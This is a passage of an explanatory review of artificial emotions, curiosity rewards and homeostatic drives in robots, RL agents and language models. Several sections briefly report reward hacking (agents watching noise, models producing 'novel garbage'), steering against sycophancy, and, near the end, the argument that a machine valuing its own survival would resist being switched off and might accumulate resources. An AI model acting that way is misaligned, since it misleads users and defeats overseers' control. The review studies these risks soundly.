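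In Psi, an emotion is a combination of these settings and the needs behind them. When a plan fails unexpectedly, the robot's sense of competence and certainty drops. Its activation rises and its resolution falls, so it acts fast and without much thought, and a high selection threshold makes it hard to distract. An observer might call this anger. These settings help in an emergency, when there is no time for detail, but do harm when the robot needs to notice why its plan failed.

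Dörner's group also had people steer the robot around the island and compared their behaviour with the program's. These comparisons are informative, but Psi has so many adjustable parts that a good match can't show which of them are right. Joscha Bach reworked the theory as MicroPsi, a software framework for building and running Psi agents, and described it in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). Dörner had published the theory mainly in German, and MicroPsi made it easier for other researchers to examine and build on.

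Psi is close to Cañamero's second level of control, and it too still lacks a comparison with an agent whose settings are not linked.

### What designers had to write by hand

Appraisal models suited training simulations best. The US Army sponsored much of the work on EMA, whose virtual people could argue with a trainee, take offence or shift blame in ways that followed from the story. In one medical example, a simulated doctor who values prolonging life above everything else becomes angry when a mother chooses morphine that may shorten her dying son's life. Because the anger follows from the doctor's goals, it shows the trainee what he cares about, whereas a random angry face would teach the trainee nothing.

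The models also made psychologists' theories more precise, because a programmer must specify exactly how likelihood affects hope. The Battleship test could then rule out some of the proposed rules.

The main limitation was that people had to write down what everything meant. For the 2.6 seconds with the pigeon, Marsella and Gratch defined eight facts and seven actions, along with the values, the delays and a special rule for inferring that an approaching bird might attack. They wrote nothing about windows, feathers or embarrassment, so the agent could not react to any of these. An earlier program by Clark Elliott had a rule that a goal in a football match is desirable if the agent supports the team that scored. EMA replaced such rules with general ones, which could handle any event once somebody had described it in terms of causes, probabilities and values. Describing the events remained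 laborious, and a character in an open conversation could meet thousands that its designers had never considered.

### Language models and learned appraisals

Large language models mostly remove this difficulty. Because they are trained on enormous amounts of text, they can generate an explanation of why a person might be hurt that a friend forgot a birthday, without anyone having written a rule about birthdays. Several recent studies have examined whether they do this through something like appraisal.

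*CAREBench* (2026) tested this by altering how a situation was appraised and comparing the resulting changes in models' and people's ratings. Claude, GPT and Qwen models mostly moved in the same direction as people, with moderate to strong correlations for negative emotions and weaker ones for positive emotions. The correlations were strongest for how relevant an event was and whether it helped or harmed a person's goals, the factors that appraisal theory treats as central. Some models that predicted negative emotions reasonably well responded much less to the changes in appraisal, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model has reasoned through the appraisal. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that all the models it tested linked emotions to whether events served a person's goals, but struggled to link them reliably to who was accountable. EMA could make that link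 because its programmers had specified who caused what.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which Gratch co-wrote, used probes, simple mathematical tests that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The researchers gave language models descriptions of emotional events and trained a separate probe for each appraisal at each layer. The probes could not detect appraisals such as pleasantness in the early layers but detected them clearly in the layers towards the end. Changing these internal representations also changed the emotion that the model inferred. So a model can learn from text something like the variables that Marsella and Gratch had to define by hand.

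That experiment concerns what a model infers about other people. An updated version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) intervened on emotion representations to control a model's own behaviour, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing what its designer intended). Emotion representations can therefore matter to safety even though no engineer built them as drives.

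In EMA, fear always concerns something the agent itself values, because its programmers gave it those values. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a language model may represent fear while attributing it to a user, a fictional character or the persona it is playing. Steering experiments don't show whose fear it is, because strengthening a model's representation of fear would change its text even if it were only writing about a frightened person. Better evidence that an emotion is the system's own would be an internal state that changes with the system's history and circumstances, such as repeated failures at a task, in ways that the human emotions in its training text can't fully explain.

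## Curiosity as a built-in drive

Curiosity moved into mainstream machine learning more successfully than any other artificial drive. A curious agent receives reward for learning about its surroundings, so it needs only a program that makes predictions, not a battery, body or human companion. Researchers call this reward intrinsic because the agent computes it itself, unlike an extrinsic reward such as the score in a game.

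### Reward for error and reward for progress

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented the first version at the Paris conference in 1990. His agent had a "world model", which predicted what the agent would observe next, and a controller, which chose its actions. The controller's reward was the size of the model's error, so the controller sought out situations that the model predicted badly. These situations supplied the examples the model needed to improve. As the predictions improved, the reward shrank, much as a norn's reward for eating shrank with its hunger. The controller then went elsewhere, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

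A year later, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out a flaw. Some events are random, so the model's error never disappears and the controller keeps going back to them. He proposed to reward improvement instead:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

The standard illustration of the flaw is a noisy television. Suppose an agent can either watch a screen of random static or play with a toy that always behaves the same way. The errors in this table are invented, and progress is how much the error falls before the next visit.

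| Visit | Television: error | Television: progress | Toy: error | Toy: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 11 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns a little about the television, such as the average brightness of static, but its error can't fall below 10. An agent that earns reward for error gets at least 10 from every visit to the television and at most 8 from the toy, so it watches static for ever. An agent that earns reward for progress gets 3 from its first look at the television. A second look would earn only 1, so it plays with the toy, which earns it 2 on each of four visits. It then takes its second look at the television and leaves both, because it can make no more progress on either. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, because the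 agent maximises its curiosity reward without learning anything.

Schmidhuber tested the progress reward in a small world with 100 states, some of which responded at random. The model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. But he did not compare the new reward with the old one, so the test doesn't show how much the change of formula contributed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) later generalised the idea, so that an agent earns reward for finding a shorter description of what it has observed.

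Progress is harder to measure than the example suggests, because a single prediction error at a flickering screen may be high or low by chance. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built the noisy television as a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the learnable half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's remaining error in the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

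| What earns reward | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Error above an estimated minimum | 1.86 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Progress after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would score 7.07, so the error-seeking agent had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for progress did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Random movement works well here because the grid has no obstacles, so a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable half.

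Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the first row, trains another network to estimate how much error will remain in each place once learning is over, and rewards only the error above that estimate. In the earlier example, the estimates would be 10 for the television and 0 for the toy. The television would then give rewards of 4, 1 and then nothing, while the toy would give 8, 6, 4 and 2. So far they have tested this only in the grid.

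### The Playground Experiment

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, wanted a robot that would move from easy skills to harder ones without a human choosing the order. But rewarding progress also had the weakness that a robot could earn reward by continually changing activities. Suppose its average error is 8 when it tries to grip objects and 2 when it makes sounds. If it compares its latest error with the one before, switching from gripping to making sounds looks like a gain of 6, although it has learned nothing.

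Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, therefore measured progress separately for each kind of situation. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot records what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. All these experiences start in one group, or "region". When a region becomes too large, the program splits it so that outcomes within each part are as similar as possible.
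3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. Progress in a region is the drop from an earlier average error to a recent one. Each average covers about 25 errors, which smooths out chance.
5. The robot considers a sample of possible actions and usually picks one from the region with the most recent progress. Occasionally it acts at random.

They first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that could move and make sounds near a toy. Sounds in one range made the toy move randomly, sounds in another made it jump to the robot, and sounds in a third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot moved. The robot learned the easy jump first, then the harder third case, and spent little time on the toy's random movement. It learned the harder case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that chose its actions at random. The random-action robot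 was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because the curious one was busy with the jump.

For the Playground Experiment, the researchers put an Aibo on a baby's play mat with toys. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg at something ("bashing"), or crouch and bite, but it could not walk. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It got a reward only for learning to predict these sensors' readings, not for biting or hitting a toy.

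In the run the researchers describe in most detail, the Aibo began by acting at random. It then spent a period just looking around, followed by one biting in every direction and one bashing in every direction. Next it looked back and forth around a single object. After that, it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could hit.

The researchers measured how often the robot used each kind of action, where it looked, and how often its biting and bashing succeeded. Because a real run took hours, they trained a simulation on several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78 per cent included a period of successful bashing. In 34 per cent of runs, the robot went through the full sequence of looking, then aimless biting and bashing, then well-aimed biting and bashing.

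The designers had not programmed this order, but they had influenced it. Turning the head required two numbers, biting added a third, and bashing needed an angle and a strength. Biting was probably easier to learn than bashing because of how they had defined the movements. The experiment is good evidence that a progress reward can order a robot's activities from simple to complex, but the robot did not invent the activities.

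Oudeyer and colleagues call the pursuit of learning progress a drive in the same sense as maintaining a food supply. But it ends only when the robot can find nothing more to learn, unlike a drive with a set point.

### Curiosity in video games

In the 2010s, programs with large neural networks learned to play many Atari games from the screen image and the score. They began by pressing buttons at random, so they learned little in games that seldom award points. One such game is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure in chambers full of traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Adding a curiosity reward to the score gives the program something to learn from between those rare rewards.

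In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived the reward for prediction error. Their program predicted only those features of the picture that helped it work out which action the agent had just taken, so static on a distant screen would earn no reward. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the method failed once the agent had a remote control, because the static then depended on the agent's actions.

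A larger team that included Pathak trained agents on curiosity alone, without any score. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The better of the two main versions collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, losing the last life brings back the original wall of bricks, which the agent has already learned to predict, so it gets more curiosity reward by staying alive.

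The team thinks this happens because game designers place new sights along the route to success, so an agent that looks for novelty also tends to score. In games where this doesn't hold, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. The team also put a television with a channel button into a simulated maze. Curious agents usually learned to reach the goal when there was no television, while agents without curiosity never did. Adding the television made the curious agents learn far more slowly, though some still reached the goal eventually.

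### Random network distillation

Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to reward novelty without predicting what happens next. One neural network, whose random settings never change, turns each screen image into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same image always produces the same list. A second network learns to reproduce these lists for the images the agent has seen, and its squared error is the reward.

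If the fixed network turns a familiar room into (0.2, 0.9) and the second network predicts (0.2, 0.8), the reward is 0.1², or 0.01. For a new room, the fixed network might output (0.7, 0.1) and the second network (0.1, 0.5), for a reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A coin toss brings no lasting reward, because the second network soon learns to match the fixed network's output for both sides and never has to predict which will come up.

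The table compares this method with the same learning program without curiosity, the same program rewarded for errors in predicting the next image, and average human players.

| Game | Random network distillation | No curiosity | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
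| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best earlier score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's hidden data was 3,700 points. The new method made a large difference in three of the six games and hardly any in the others. It was also slow, since most experiments used nearly two billion frames of play.

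Agents rewarded for prediction error scored low on Montezuma's Revenge because the researchers had unintentionally created a noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, they had the game occasionally repeat an action at random. An agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room, so it kept going back and forth between the two.

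Random network distillation avoids this trap, but only because there are just two rooms to learn. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, its remaining error was 2.22 when the networks received the agent's position and 6.84 when they received the pixels. Every random pattern was a new image, so the pixel input never stopped being novel.

Burda and colleagues reported two other weaknesses. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began playing with dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. They suggested that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and the agent has seen few of them. The agent also failed to plan ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last two doors block the way out. The agent rarely saved two keys for those doors, because opening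 the nearer ones brought an immediate reward.

### Training language models to be curious

By 2025 researchers were adding curiosity to the training of language models. In a common method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle on a few approaches too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, rewarded a model for answers that it had itself considered improbable:

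reward = correctness + *w* × min(|correctness| ÷ *κ*, *α* × surprise)

*w* is the weight of curiosity, *α* scales the surprise and *κ* limits the bonus. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, *w* is 1 and *κ* is 2. A surprising correct answer then earns up to 1.5, while a wrong answer never earns more than −0.5, however strange it is. Without a limit, the model could offset the penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer strange enough. Dai and colleagues also used disagreement between several estimates of the expected reward as a sign of novelty, and reduced *w* as training went on. Their methods raised scores on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, by about three percentage points.

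In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) had less success adding random network distillation directly. They applied it to the internal activity of a small Qwen model and compared average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 43.42 |
| Correctness only | 45.63 |
| Correctness and novelty | 45.08 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93 |
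| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.81 |

With novelty in the reward, the model also scored lower on tests of general abilities than it had at the start, even though Punjwani and Goldblum rewarded novelty only in correct answers. When they rewarded it in wrong answers too, the model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". To protect the model's general abilities, they trained a separate copy to explore. A second copy then learned from the first copy's correct, well-formed solutions, without any reward for novelty. The table shows that repeating the process produced part of the gain.

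Other work uses the word "curiosity" for a different mechanism. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app. Curiosity here works like Simon's interrupts rather than as a reward. "Intrinsic reward" has also acquired a second meaning. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes methods that use a model's own certainty as the reward when no program can check its answers. This is nearly the opposite of curiosity because it favours answers the model already finds likely.

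Curiosity is far from standard even outside language models. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that most practical systems still explore by making small random changes to their actions.

### Why this drive survived

Curiosity probably outlasted artificial fear and loneliness because it was a single formula that researchers could add to any reinforcement learner and test on the same games others used. Gadanho's artificial emotions were a table of weights for one robot in one maze. Random network distillation has since reached drug discovery, where *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses it to encourage a program to propose more varied molecules.

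The history of the formula supports this explanation. Schmidhuber had identified the problem with rewarding error by 1991, yet researchers went back to rewarding error in 2017, even though rewarding progress was better in theory. Burda and colleagues explain that measures of progress took too much computation to use on a large scale.

But Tyrrell's formula for thirst also fitted on one line, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. Curiosity helps an agent earn a reward that its user has already chosen, such as points in a game, whereas thirst gives it a need that the user doesn't share. People who had no interest in artificial animals therefore had a reason to try curiosity.

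The shared tests also made curiosity look more general than it was. Its best-known success came in a game that researchers had chosen because ordinary learners failed at it, and that human designers had filled with things worth finding. Curiosity also suits some learners better than others. A language model trained to seek novelty can lose existing abilities that the new reward does not measure, a risk that a network starting from random settings does not face.

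Engineers working on language models have responded by making curiosity temporary. Dai and colleagues phase it out during training, and Punjwani and Goldblum never deploy their explorers. The finished model may solve more problems as a result, but it has no variable that pushes it to explore in the way that one of Kismet's variables pushed the robot to look for company.

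## Homeostasis as a reward function

Unlike curiosity, hunger and thirst have set points, and neuroscientists have turned them into a reward that any reinforcement learner can use. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) wanted to connect two theories of animal behaviour. Theories of homeostasis explained which deficits an animal has to correct, but not how it learns to find food in a changing world. Reinforcement learning could explain that learning, but only if the reward was already defined. Keramati and Gutkin calculated the reward from the deficits, which gave Hull's drive theory a new mathematical form.

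### Reward as a fall in drive

The drive, *D*, is the distance between the agent's internal variables and their set points. In the simplest version this is ordinary straight-line distance, so for an animal that needs food and water:

*D* = √(food deficit² + water deficit²)

reward = *D* before − *D* after

An animal that lacks 3 units of food and 4 of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. If it drinks 2 units, the drive falls to √(9 + 4) = 3.61, and the reward is 1.39.

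| Deficits at the start | Action | *D* before | *D* after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food 3, water 4 | Drink 2 units | 5 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| Food 3, water 4 | Eat 2 units | 5 | 4.12 | 0.88 |
| Food 3, water 0 | Eat 2 units | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| None | Drink 2 units | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The same meal gives a reward of 2 when the animal is only hungry and 0.88 when it is also thirsty. Real animals show a similar effect. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The last row differs from Creatures, where a norn that had eaten its fill got no reward for eating more. Here, going past the set point is penalised as much as falling short of it.

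With straight-line distance, if food is the only need, 2 units of it are worth the same to a starving animal as to a slightly hungry one, which is unrealistic. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer a drive that grows faster than the deficit. If *D* is the square of the deficit, cutting hunger from 4 to 2 gives a reward of 12, and cutting it from 2 to 0 gives 4. Squaring also makes an agent cautious, because four separate deviations of 1 add up to 4, while a single deviation of 4 counts as 16.

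### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Reinforcement learners usually apply a discount factor, *g*, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If the drive starts at *D*₀ and then takes the values *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on, the total reward is:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *g*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *g*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. *D*₁ appears as −*D*₁ and as +*g**D*₁, which together make −(1 − *g*)*D*₁. In the same way, the two terms with *D*₂ make −(1 − *g*)*g**D*₂. If the agent ends at its set point, no term is left over at the end, and so:

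total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *g*)(*D*₁ + *g**D*₂ + *g*²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, which depends only on where it starts. It can raise the total only by keeping the later deviations small, so maximising reward and staying near the set point are the same task.

The table compares two routes from a drive of 5 to the set point. On the second, the agent lets its condition worsen before recovering.

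| Route | Rewards | Total with *g* = 0.9 | Total with *g* = 0.99 | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 4.61 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 5, 8, 3, 0 | −3, 5, 3 | 3.93 | 4.89 | 5 |

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive, so an agent could nearly starve and lose nothing if it later recovered. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future, but their proof shows that discounting is needed only when the reward is based on changes in the drive. An agent penalized by *D* at every step would prefer the first route even without discounting. The column for 0.99 shows that an agent that discounts only slightly gets a weak signal that the second route is worse.

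The theory explains some behaviour that Hull's could not, such as a response that moves the body away from its set point before anything has disturbed it. In one experiment, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that maximised discounted reward learned the same response.

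Animals must also learn without dying in the process. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and had not yet learned which direction was better. Over 1,500 moves, none got further than 61 units away, because an agent that wandered off usually stepped back and had already learned that going further was punishing. This worked because every move was small and reversible, whereas a robot at the top of a staircase can make a single move that it cannot undo.

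### When the reward comes apart from the need

Food takes time to digest, but animals learn from it almost at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates, mostly from taste and smell, how the food will affect the body, and calculates reward from that estimate. This assumption fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. It also explains why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories.

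The proof holds only if such estimates are right on average. Keramati and Gutkin also model very tasty food, by adding a fixed bonus, *T*, to the reward for each helping. If *D* is the squared deficit and a helping contains *K* units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T* ÷ 2*K*. With a bonus of 8 and helpings of 2 units, the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher, and overeats. An engineer who adds a small reward for the act of eating, perhaps to speed up learning, would also make the agent overeat.

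The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to extend it to novelty or social rewards, the needs that had most interested Kismet's designer.

### Agents trained only for homeostasis

Naoto Yoshida, now at Kyoto University, has spent several years training agents whose only goal is to keep their internal variables in balance. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes one of his earlier systems, a "neural homeostat" that combined direct control of the body with behaviour such as eating and drinking. In another, he treated homeostasis as a survival problem and had the agent maximise its chance of staying alive over many steps. Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi (2024) compared several ways of turning homeostasis into a reward, and found that rewarding the agent for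 a fall in drive worked best. The agents' behaviour changed with their internal state, although nobody had programmed separate behaviours for each need, whereas Gadanho's robot had started with three ready-made behaviours.

Learning is harder when an agent has several needs at once. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), each resource was concentrated in a different part of a grid, and the agent could see only the squares around it. If it stayed where one resource was plentiful, its internal levels of the others fell. Agents with a separate learner for each need did better than agents with one learner for all of them. This agrees with Tyrrell's finding that a mechanism should keep the demands of different needs separate until it chooses an action.

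### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked what would make such an agent help another. They based their simplest test on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner, which cannot get food for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

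The possessor's drive is about 2.9 greater when its energy is low than when it is high. If it eats, its energy is certain to be high at the next step. If it has high energy and passes the food instead, it has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.3. An agent that cares only about its own energy therefore has no reason to share. Yoshida and Man changed this by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

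*D* = *D* of possessor + 0.5 × *D* of partner

Feeding a hungry partner now earns a reward of about 1.5, which easily outweighs the risk. If both agents are hungry, eating still earns twice as much as passing the food, so the agent holding it eats first. This is in effect Sony's ego-parameter set to two thirds.

They trained 20 possessors under each of four conditions. Possessors with no information about the partner hardly ever shared food, and neither did those that could see the partner's energy but were not coupled to it. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed food very often as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

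The results were similar when the agents had to carry food along a row of five squares, and when both could move around a field. In the field, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other one fed it. Accidents could also immobilise either agent without warning, so a selfish agent might have gained from keeping a potential rescuer alive. Yet uncoupled agents did not learn to help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. In the first test this is true by design, because sharing never benefits the possessor. The field test gives more independent support, though only for one learning method.

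In the last experiment the possessor could not read the partner's energy directly. Each agent had an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from its internal state. The possessor learned to work out its own state from its expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of squares.

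| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's estimated state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the partner's estimated state | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Unsurprisingly, agents learned to help when helping was rewarded. The more useful finding is that information about another's distress made no difference unless that distress affected the agent's own reward. The experiment also relied on two conditions that would not hold between an AI system and a person. First, both agents had identical bodies and expressions, so the possessor could understand its partner by understanding itself. Second, the partner's expression always reflected its energy, so the possessor could improve the expression only by feeding the partner. The reward in this version depends on what the possessor reads in the expression, so making the partner look well fed without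 feeding it, had that been possible, would have produced the same reward.

### Man and Damasio's vulnerable machines

Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) had earlier argued for such agents on more philosophical grounds in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They object that the common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves out whose goals they are. A chess program pursues a win that matters only to people. Living things have a more basic goal, to stay alive, and their other goals serve it. Man and Damasio propose giving machines the same goal, along with bodies that can fail. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a machine able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop something equivalent to feelings to guide its behaviour.

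Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects its ability to look after itself. Their agents in the field are vulnerable in this sense because a starving agent cannot walk to food. Kismet lacked this vulnerability because loneliness did not harm it.

Vulnerability gives a machine a practical reason to act before a need becomes urgent, but it is much less clear that vulnerability would produce feelings. Gadanho's simulated robot, which would stop if its battery ran out, learned to recharge by using ordinary numerical estimates. Neither this robot nor the later homeostatic experiments required feelings.

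The proposal also raises a safety problem, because people need to be able to switch a machine off, and a machine that puts its own survival first has a reason to stop them. Keramati and Gutkin's reward does not create this motive by itself. Total reward can never exceed the starting drive, so an agent already at its set point can expect no more than zero future reward. If being switched off only stops further reward from being added, such an agent loses nothing, though a hungry one loses the reward it would have got from eating. To make an agent value survival itself, the designer has to add something, such as counting death as a very large deviation or rewarding the probability of survival, as Yoshida did in one of his systems. Engineers can therefore use homeostatic reward without adopting Man and Damasio's goal of self-preservation.

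### Do bounded needs make an agent safe?

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern an agent that maximises something without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues that homeostatic goals avoid this because too much of a thing harms the goal it was supposed to serve. The formula partly supports his argument, since no amount of food can raise an agent's total reward above *D*₀ and every unit beyond the set point lowers it.

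In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) tested whether learning agents could respect such limits. The agents collected food on an open five-by-five grid, and in some tasks they lost points for having too little or too much of it inside them. Pihlakas trained several versions of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each and repeated the training 100 times. He also tested a program of hand-written rules and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which he ran once on each task.

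| Task | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best learners collected food almost perfectly but kept it within range no better than chance. The rules show that the task was possible, much as Bryson's short list of priorities had matched a far more complicated network. Even when the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best trained agent scored only −72.91. The scores do not distinguish eating too much from eating too little. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to regulate their energy with one of the same three algorithms, so the failure is not inherent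 in reinforcement learning. It may be due to how Pihlakas presented the rewards or to the amount of training.

### Language models that ate without limit

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, only numbers. At each step the model received the level of an internal variable, its target and the rewards so far, and replied with an amount to consume. The level also drifted up or down at random. At every step where the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of the deviation. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps.

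With one variable, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent variables, they often began well and then drove one variable far above its target. The most extreme run was GPT-4o mini's.

| Step | Amount consumed | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The test also gave one point for every unit consumed, like Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food, but these points were too few to justify what the model did. At step 99 it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models seldom recovered once they began to behave this way.

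In another test, the models could add ten units a step to two totals, and each unit brought a smaller reward as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 and 154. By the test's formula, its last ten units added about 0.9 to its reward, and would have added 6.3 if they had gone to the neglected total. Telling the models that they needed to balance the two totals helped, but did not prevent every failure.

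Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that the models may fall back on maximisation because it is so common in their training, or that they may copy their own recent answers. Copying fits the details better. In the extreme run, the amounts mostly rose by five at a time, from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and so on, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than trying to get as much as possible. In a third test, where the models harvested a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It was still doing so at the end, when the stock was full and a model with a general tendency to maximise would have taken more.

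Both models are far behind current ones, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures without reporting how common they were. The models were also only instructed to keep a number within range, not trained with a drive to do so. Their failures show that describing a bounded goal to a model does not guarantee bounded behaviour, but they don't show how safely a homeostatic agent would behave if its training had rewarded it for staying near a set point.

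### Unlimited resources for a limited need

Even an agent that regulates itself perfectly may have a reason to acquire more and more. A person can eat only so much today but can always make tomorrow's dinner more certain. Suppose that running out of energy would mean a deviation of 5, and that an agent's only energy store has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Its expected deviation is 0.5. A second, independent store cuts this to 0.05, a third to 0.005 and a fourth to 0.0005. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if extra stores have no drawbacks for the agent, it should keep building them even though its need for energy is limited.

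Adding a penalty for building changes the result. If the penalty is 0.01 per store, the third store is worth having because it saves 0.045, but the fourth is not because it saves only 0.0045. Animals face such penalties all the time, since gathering food takes energy and exposes them to danger. A powerful AI system might lose very little by building each additional store, and most of the harm could fall on other people. The designer would have to make that harm matter to the agent, perhaps by giving it a set point for how much it owns or how far it changes its surroundings. These limits work only if the agent measures everything it could accumulate.

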